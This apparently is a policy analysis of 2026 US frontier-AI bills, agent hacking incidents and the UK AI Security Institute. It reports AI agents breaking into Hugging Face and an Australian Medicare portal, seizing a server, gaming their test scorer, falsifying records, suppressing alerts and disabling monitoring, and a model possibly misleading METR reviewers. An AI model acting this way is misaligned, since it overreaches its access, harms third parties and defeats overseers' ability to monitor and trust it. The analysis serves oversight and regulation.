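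The federal duties apply only to developers above 10^26 operations, but the July clause's ban on state rules protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model. A developer just below that threshold would have no federal duties, and states could not impose new ones on it in the three areas. Each time the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold, more developers would fall into this gap.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would close this gap. Under "floor preemption", the federal law would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave more protective ones in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). States could then regulate developers that the federal law does not cover.

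Somebody would still have to decide which laws are "more protective". California's SB 53 is stricter than the July bill on the retailer in the table above, because it would require the retailer to publish a framework. But it is weaker on incidents, because its deadline is longer and its definitions are narrower. Courts would have to weigh these differences against each other if they compared whole laws, while comparing each provision separately might leave developers following a mixture of federal and state rules.

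This is roughly what the technology industry wants to avoid. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated in 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it reveals little about the cost of three similar laws for frontier developers.

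According to Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, the revision would also embed independent evaluators in the largest laboratories and require reports of near misses as well as incidents. It would let the government order specific corrections or pause a model when a developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. That would partly meet Bogen's objection. Reports of near misses would also help with the states' problem of small numbers, since near misses should be more common than serious incidents. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so the definition of a near miss was still unknown.

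### Where the bill stands

The House referred the July bill mainly to its Energy and Commerce Committee. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

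The next Congress should be more favorable to the bill, though Democrats still couldn't pass it alone. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House used that word for a Utah bill with the same compute threshold. This is only weak evidence about how Trump would treat a federal law, because he has asked for a single national standard. But the November revision does less to create one, so the change that makes the bill more attractive to Democrats could lose the Republican votes it still needs.

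## United States bills that would let government delay or stop a model

Most of the FRONTIER Act concerns reporting and verification, but it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency. Other federal proposals are mainly meant to delay or stop models. These proposals differ widely in what officials would have to show before acting, and some would stop fewer models than one would expect from their names.

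To compare the proposals, suppose that each has become law and that a company with $4 billion in annual revenue plans to release a new model on 1 June 2028. Training took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $300 million. In controlled tests, the model broke into a replica of a power company's network without human help in three of ten attempts, but it has not harmed anyone.

### Review before release

Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would have the NSA examine each covered model before release and after any substantial modification. MeriTalk reports that developers would hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.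 It would have 30 days to do so, plus a single 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

If our example company gives the NSA access on 1 April, the review ends on 1 May, or on 31 May with the extension. If the NSA had not finished by 31 May, the company could release the model the next day. If the agency's testers reproduced the break-ins and recommended limiting the model's hacking functions to vetted customers, the company would generally have to make that change before release. A recommendation that no company could carry out would in effect ban the model. MeriTalk mentions no level of damage that the NSA must prove and no special appeal, so the company would presumably have to challenge the decision in court under the general law on federal agencies.

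The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Sens. Josh Hawley (Republican of Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat of Connecticut), sounds stricter. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join it and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The U.S. Senate text would ban anyone from deploying such a model without meeting these duties, with a fine of at least $1 million a day.

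The ban on deployment therefore depends on whether the developer cooperates. If our company supplied everything the department asked for, it could apparently release the model on schedule, with the break-ins recorded in a formal risk report. If it withheld the weights and released the model anyway, it would owe at least $30 million for June alone. Biometric Update mentions no time limit for a test, so if one ran long, the department and the developer could dispute whether the developer had to wait for the result. The department would also use test results to develop a plan for permanent oversight, possibly including licences, and send it to Congress within 360 days of enactment.

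OpenAI proposed a milder kind of review in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, critiques the proposal provision by provision. Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could only recommend changes. The developer would make the final decision and publish CAISI's findings with its own response. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

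So our company could release its model on 1 June with a public statement that its safeguards were good enough. Khan calls this arrangement "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". Even so, the public would get the government's own test results for a leading American model, which no federal law now guarantees.

### Orders after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, deals with systems already in use. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a company to do any of these things.

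The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it acts in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
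- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because an incident must already have happened, but broader because three of the four kinds of incident require no harm.

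The break-ins in our example would not justify an order, because the bill excludes events in structured testing. But suppose the company releases the model, and on 10 June a customer asks it to look for flaws in the customer's own website. The model instead breaks into a real power company's network. Homeland Security could order a shutdown that day. The company would have until 12 June to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it filed within 60 days. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

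The bill is less suited to a deliberate attack by a criminal customer. The model would be serving its operator's goal, so the bill would probably cover the attack only if it reached the threshold for deaths or damage. This is a serious gap, because much of the worry about models that can hack is about people misusing them.

The bill may also miss new models. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads this as income from the system itself. Under that reading, a model released in June 2028 would not be covered that year, because it earned nothing in 2027. Homeland Security could fix this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

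### Asking a judge to stop a model

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let a court decide whether to halt a model. Politico published the text on 16 October 2026. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would check the largest developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. To halt a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

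The judge could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no recently disclosed incident at a leading AI company had caused harm on this scale.

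If an evaluator saw our model's results on 1 May and considered the danger imminent, Commerce would hear by 4 May. Its case would be difficult to make, because three successful break-ins show that the model can break in but not that anyone is about to use it that way, and the company would argue that its safeguards block such requests. Commerce might well lose, or decide not to file. The company could release the model in the meantime unless the judge ordered otherwise.

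Anthropic had asked for a stronger power in June. Quartz (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" and comparing AI to cars, aircraft and medicines. Under the framework Anthropic published alongside Amodei's essay, Khan writes, government could block or reverse deployments that failed tests. Two days later the Commerce Department issued its export-control order against Anthropic's models. Anthropic later objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power in a Senate bill, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. The June order may explain some of the company's caution, though a developer also has a commercial interest in limiting government's power to stop its models.

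| | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Planned release or substantial modification | Incident outside testing | Failure to cooperate with testing | Imminent risk of catastrophic harm |
| Evidence | NSA tests and the developer's information | A finding that an incident occurred | Refusal to take part or hand over material | Enough to persuade a judge |
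| Who decides? | NSA, through recommendations | Homeland Security | The statute bans deployment; the Energy Department runs the tests | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| How long? | 30 to 60 days | Immediate | No stated limit | Depends on the court |
| Appeal | Presumably an ordinary court challenge | Reconsideration, then an appeals court | Presumably an ordinary court challenge | Presumably an ordinary appeal |
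| If the agency is late | Developer may release | Model stays off | Unclear | Model stays available |
| Our example | Company must follow NSA's recommendations | No order before release | No ban if the company cooperates | Probably no order |

### Would publishing the findings be enough?

Only the American AI Security Act would likely hold back our example model because of what the testers found. Supporters of such powers say this is the problem with relying on information. Gottheimer complained that Trump's voluntary framework "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders in September that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

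After the attack on Hugging Face, ten House members from both parties complained that OpenAI had not noticed for a week what its agents had done, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. A developer cannot promptly report an incident it has not noticed, which strengthens the case for independent testing even if the testers have no power to block a release.

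The supporters' claim is too broad. A published finding can lead customers to demand better safeguards, and it can help a victim prove in court that the developer knew of a danger. But these pressures are much weaker when the harm falls on people who are not the developer's customers, such as households that would lose electricity in an attack on a power company. Khan finds disclosure combined with liability workable for most of OpenAI's framework but not for the worst risks, because a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe.

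Testing before release would still miss some dangers. Daniel Ho of Stanford has urged lawmakers to combine testing with reports of what goes wrong after release, according to Biometric Update. The Gottheimer and Lieu bills could complement each other, because the NSA would review a model before release and Homeland Security could act once it was in use.

### Delay and missed deadlines

Opponents worry that reviews will slow useful products as well as dangerous ones. A developer that substantially modified its model four times a year would spend between 120 and 240 days a year under NSA review if the reviews ran one after another. Some of those modifications might fix dangerous flaws, and a review could delay those fixes. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

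Gottheimer replies that his bill is not about stopping AI. The NSA could also do much of its work while the company runs its own tests, so the extra delay might be short. Urgent safety repairs and minor updates should have a faster route.

The proposals by Gottheimer and OpenAI limit delay by letting a developer release its model if the agency misses a deadline. This protects companies from an agency that never answers, but it also means that fewer models get a full review when the agency is busiest. Suppose the NSA has two teams, each of which needs 45 days per model, and five developers submit models on the same day. The teams would finish two models on day 45, two more on day 90, and the last on day 135. With a 60-day limit, the developers could release three of the five before the NSA had finished reviewing them. This could happen without the developers coordinating, since competitors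 often release models close together.

Reversing the rule would let officials block a model by not finishing their review. The last developer in the queue would wait more than four months, even if its model was harmless. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Congress could allow a second, short extension if the agency explained in writing why it needed one. Congress would also have to fund enough reviewers to test the models, whatever deadlines it set.

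Khan expects the shortage of experts to be a bigger constraint than the cost of computing, because testing a finished model costs much less than training one. She also questions the need for a large private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff might be able to do the assessments themselves, and they would not depend on fees from the companies they examined.

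### Orders from officials and orders from judges

An official can stop a model in hours, which matters if AI agents are attacking a hospital, but might also use that power to act on a grudge. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge found that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for the company's public criticism, not because of a credible threat. Fear of political misuse is therefore reasonable, whatever one thinks of Anthropic's draft.

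Requiring a judge's approval first would reduce this danger. Commerce would have to set out its evidence and answer the company's objections, which it did not do in public before the June order. Getting approval would take time and might lead to a worse technical decision, since few judges know much about AI models. The government's evidence might also be classified.

Safety advocates objected to Anthropic's draft. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, cites the journalist Shakeel Hashim's argument that the draft would make a model much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it. The company called the wording on the preemption of state laws imprecise, but did not say the same about the role of the judge.

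Much of the problem comes from the high standard of proof. A judge can sometimes issue a temporary order within days, but requiring imminent catastrophe rules out many cases in which a short pause would be sensible. It would be better to let a named official stop a model for perhaps 14 days on the basis of written technical findings, with the order expiring unless a judge extended it. Officials could then respond to an emergency, but they could not keep a model off the market for months without proving their case. The Kill Switch Act would let the government act quickly, but the company would have to go to court, and its model could stay off in the meantime.

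### Would companies stop reporting problems?

A developer's own incident report may be the best evidence for shutting down its system. Opponents fear that companies will therefore investigate incidents less thoroughly, write vaguer reports or not report them at all.

A company might plausibly hide an incident to avoid a shutdown, because the fines in the Kill Switch Act alone give it little reason to report one. Suppose a company's model earns $10 million a day and conceals its actions from the company's monitoring. The company has 15 days to report this. If it does and the government orders a 30-day shutdown, it would lose $300 million in sales. If it doesn't, the maximum fine is $2 million a day, so it would have to miss the deadline by 150 days before the fines reached the same amount. It would pay no fine if nobody found out. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation could change the calculation,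 and because the bill requires orders to be proportionate, a company that reports might face only a brief restriction.

The bill gives companies some incentive to report problems. It exempts confidential submissions from public records laws, and Homeland Security must consider voluntary disclosure when it sets a fine. But the prospect of a smaller fine gives a company little reason to report a problem if it expects to lose its main product as a result. The department could publish a policy of using milder measures, such as slowing a system down, when a company reports promptly and can contain the problem. Congress could also tie the penalty for concealment to revenue.

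A bill's effect on companies' candour depends on where the evidence comes from. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would run its own tests, so a company could not hide a dangerous ability just by leaving it out of a report. The company might still withhold training details that would help the testers. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a company would have less reason to hide a bad result, because the result alone would not block its model, though the company might worry that the result would encourage Congress to adopt licensing.

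Evaluators also have incentives to be lenient. Anthropic's draft lets the developer pay them directly, as long as the fee does not depend on the result, and they certify their own qualifications. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. An evaluator whose warning could take a client's model off the market would have even more reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this through licences for verifiers.

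### Prospects in the next Congress

Like the FRONTIER Act, the three bills will expire in early January unless Congress passes them first. Lieu is trying to get a vote on his bill before then, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. He will have more influence in the new Congress, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. Gottheimer wants the new House to start with national security and critical infrastructure, which suits his own bill.

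In the Senate, Hawley could supply one of the Republican votes Democrats will need. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee again, favours federal standards and continuous testing by government and outside groups. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that her proposal leaves enforcement to later negotiations, so it could allow an agency order or a court order. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, has said he wants a role for "independent judges", which could mean courts or outside assessors.

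These bills may also look moderate compared with other proposals. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar have proposed pausing all advanced AI development until Congress creates a new safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

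President Trump is the largest obstacle to these bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax" and suggested that strong regulation would ruin the industry. Yet his administration restricted Anthropic's models in June, so it does not object to every use of government power over AI. It might accept a narrow authority for Homeland Security more readily than Anthropic's draft, which would require a judge to approve orders that the government has already shown it can issue alone.

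## The incidents of 2026 as a test of reporting duties

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of real organisations while developers were training or testing the agents. In the best-documented cases, the agents ran mainly on unreleased models, took some data and injured nobody. These events are a hard test for reporting laws because many legal definitions of an AI incident describe something closer to a disaster.

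### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest account of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. The best evidence on the breach at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is a set of government emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges by date.

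| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | OpenAI agents in training reach the internet without permission and leave messages for one another | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into Medicare's statistics portal | Apparently nobody |
| 26–27 June | Agents take administrator control of an internal OpenAI server, and an alert follows | On-call staff trace the alert to a hacking test but advise that the test need not stop |
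| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to discover the takeover and shut the server down | Incident responders, though their leaders do not grasp that the agents are communicating |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
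| 20–21 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents, tells Hugging Face and announces it the next day | Everyone |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Nobody there reads the email until the next day |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | Australia's signals intelligence agency |
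| 19 September | A minister's staff inform the prime minister's office | Senior ministers and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | Australia announces the breach | The public |

The Medicare delay was 83 days by Australian dates, from the agent's breach on 19 June to the email. Using the American date for the breach gives 84 days.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

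The company found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed old training and test runs after the July attack. It then waited at least 29 days before emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Other developers were also slow to disclose incidents. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months late. There is less evidence that Google was slow. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report mainly about Medicare, mentions that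 Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a security test in May, but does not report when Google learned of this or disclosed it.

### Applying the definitions

The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger California's disclosure rules, according to a Politico report cited by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The main reason seems to be that nobody was hurt. The main model was unreleased, but SB 53 applies from the start of training, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*.

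SB 53 does count deception by a model even if no harm results, as long as the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Some evidence of deception appears in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that agents tried to fool the automated scorer of their hacking test and looked for ways to falsify records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified entries.

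The law's exclusion for tests meant to provoke deception would probably not apply, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. The company could still reply that cheating on a test does not show a greater risk of catastrophe. A California official could have argued for requiring a report, but the argument would not have been easy to make. The New York and Illinois laws, which were not yet in force, use similar definitions.

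The EU's Code of Practice is broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI did notify the EU of the attack. It is unclear whether the AI Act's exclusion for research models applied, because the main model in the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. However, METR attributes about 5% of the agents to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. If only the prototype had taken part, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the attack.

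It is less clear that the Code's reporting duty covers the Medicare case. The model was unreleased, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

The table below applies these two sets of rules and two of the federal bills to the incidents. The dates assume that the duty applied and that the deadline ran from 20 July for Hugging Face and 12 August for Medicare. A question mark means the answer is uncertain.

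| | California (SB 53) | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act (July bill) | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an unreleased model covered? | Yes, above the compute threshold | Perhaps not, if it is only for research (?) | Yes, above the compute threshold | Perhaps not, if it has earned nothing (?) |
| Does an event during testing count? | Yes, except deception in a test meant to provoke it | Probably (?) | Probably (?) | No, but an attack outside the test environment might (?) |
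| Does access without mass harm count? | Only with deception that shows greater catastrophic risk (?) | Yes for Hugging Face; doubtful for Medicare (?) | Probably, as a loss of control (?) | Yes, if the system hid its actions or pursued an unintended goal |
| When does the deadline start to run? | When the developer discovers the incident | When it learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved | Probably on discovery (?) | Probably on discovery (?) |
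| Hugging Face report due | 4 August | 25 July | 23 July | 4 August |
| Medicare report due | 27 August | 17 August | 15 August | 27 August |

OpenAI knew enough on 21 July to meet all four reporting deadlines for the Hugging Face incident. It would have missed all four for the Medicare incident, and would have missed the longest by about two weeks. A clear duty to report would therefore have made little difference to how quickly OpenAI announced the better-known Hugging Face incident, but it could have led the company to notify Australia sooner.

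### The problem of noticing

A deadline that runs from discovery gives a developer little reason to look for incidents. It also leaves room for argument about what the developer has to discover before the deadline starts to run. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had seized control of one of its servers. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and that counted as a loss of control, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials might not have understood the report before the break-in, but they could have asked why the company had restarted the tests.

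In August, OpenAI proposed a narrower rule. It asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It suggested covering conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. The rule would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the Medicare breach, but not the takeover of OpenAI's own server that preceded the attack. The revised FRONTIER Act might cover the takeover as a near miss.

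Unreleased models may need closer monitoring than public ones, but in July OpenAI monitored its unreleased models less closely. The company reported that the guardrails on its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it had switched some of them off to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during training, which allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. But California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, and that the training run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. The company also reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California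 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Searching old records is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, CAISI's annual budget would run out in less than 20 days. A regulator could not afford to do this search itself, so it would have to order the developer to search and then check samples of the results.

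### Small harms and foreign victims

Some threshold for harm is reasonable, because if developers had to report every time an agent misbehaved in training, the serious cases might be overlooked among thousands of trivial ones. But unauthorised access to somebody else's computer is a much narrower category. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A modest office could handle that many short notices in a year and ask for full reports on the worst. Anonymised totals drawn from dozens of cases would also be more informative than the states' totals are likely to be.

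The Medicare breach shows why minor cases are worth reporting. The agent took little of value, but it got into a government system without anyone there noticing, and a criminal could have used the same gap next. OpenAI's Jason Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

Under every duty in the table, reports go to an American or European authority, so Australia would have had to rely on foreign officials to pass a report on. Confidentiality rules might have delayed this. Australia is considering its own mandatory reporting regime for AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Such a regime would need a named recipient who could alert the rest of the government, since OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

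The secrecy of internal use can also confuse officials after an incident becomes public. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the July prototype as a model that OpenAI had "released", although only a small number of its staff used it. A release could have triggered California's duty to publish a transparency report, whereas the confidential summaries of internal use did not have to mention the warnings in May.

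OpenAI set out a voluntary disclosure framework on 16 September and used it to reveal six more incidents. Staff report cases to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The framework commits OpenAI to publishing some findings before it has finished investigating them, which improves on its handling of Medicare. But OpenAI wrote the criteria and decides which cases meet them.

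### What METR could and could not check

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the July attack at OpenAI's invitation. Three researchers spent six days at the company's offices over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers.

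They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how the test would score them, rather than for the answers. Outsiders could hardly have learned this motive from Hugging Face's records, which show only what the agents did there.

OpenAI set the limits of METR's review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July, while METR gives 26 June to 13 July. The difference hardly mattered, because METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but not the description of the review's scope and terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the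 report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It could not query the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away, and had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. The agreement also excluded:

- the misuse of servers in May and the further compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July;
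- how well the safeguards had worked and how far the security breach extended;
- how the behaviour had arisen in training;
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack.

Another weakness was that the researchers had too much data to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making errors and judging the agents too charitably, and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

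METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is to its credit, but it shows the drawback of relying on access that a company can refuse next time. METR has called for fuller investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these could take weeks or months.

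### Inquiries with legal powers

Australia's parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Such committees can generally summon witnesses and documents, but in practice they cannot force a chief executive in California to attend. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon, the chief strategy officer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

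Kwon apologised. He said the delay occurred because the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for their technical counterparts. METR could not have investigated this, because its agreement excluded OpenAI's response. The committee had to rely largely on Kwon's word for what the agents had done.

Parliament also obtained evidence about the government in November, when a minister released almost 100 pages of messages at a senator's request. The messages show that officials first rated the breach as low impact and that the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Governments can have their own reasons to keep an incident quiet, so a law that relies on an agency to inform the public should also set the agency a deadline for doing so.

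California's attorney general has used stronger powers. He announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control but disclosed only 27 publicly. The company itself reported these incidents, and they were not necessarily all successful attacks. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

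The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two named defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The state is also asking for an order requiring the company to change how it tests its models, which would matter much more.

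## The UK AI Security Institute's public reports

Britain has the closest thing to a public diagnostic of AI. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models itself and, unlike CAISI, its American counterpart, still publishes many of the results. But it has no legal right to test a model, and no law sets a schedule for its reports.

### A testing body without legal powers

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute that November at a summit on AI safety.

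The institute belonged to the science ministry until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister. He broke up the ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute already had a close link to the prime minister's office, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had also advised Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, on AI.

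The institute tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, often before release, and shares its findings with them so that they can strengthen their safeguards. It does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. In its 2024 manifesto the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* complained that the government had still not introduced a bill, and proposed the institute as the regulator. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the AI minister, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

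### How the institute lost and regained access

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving the institute access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

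Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI as well as Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

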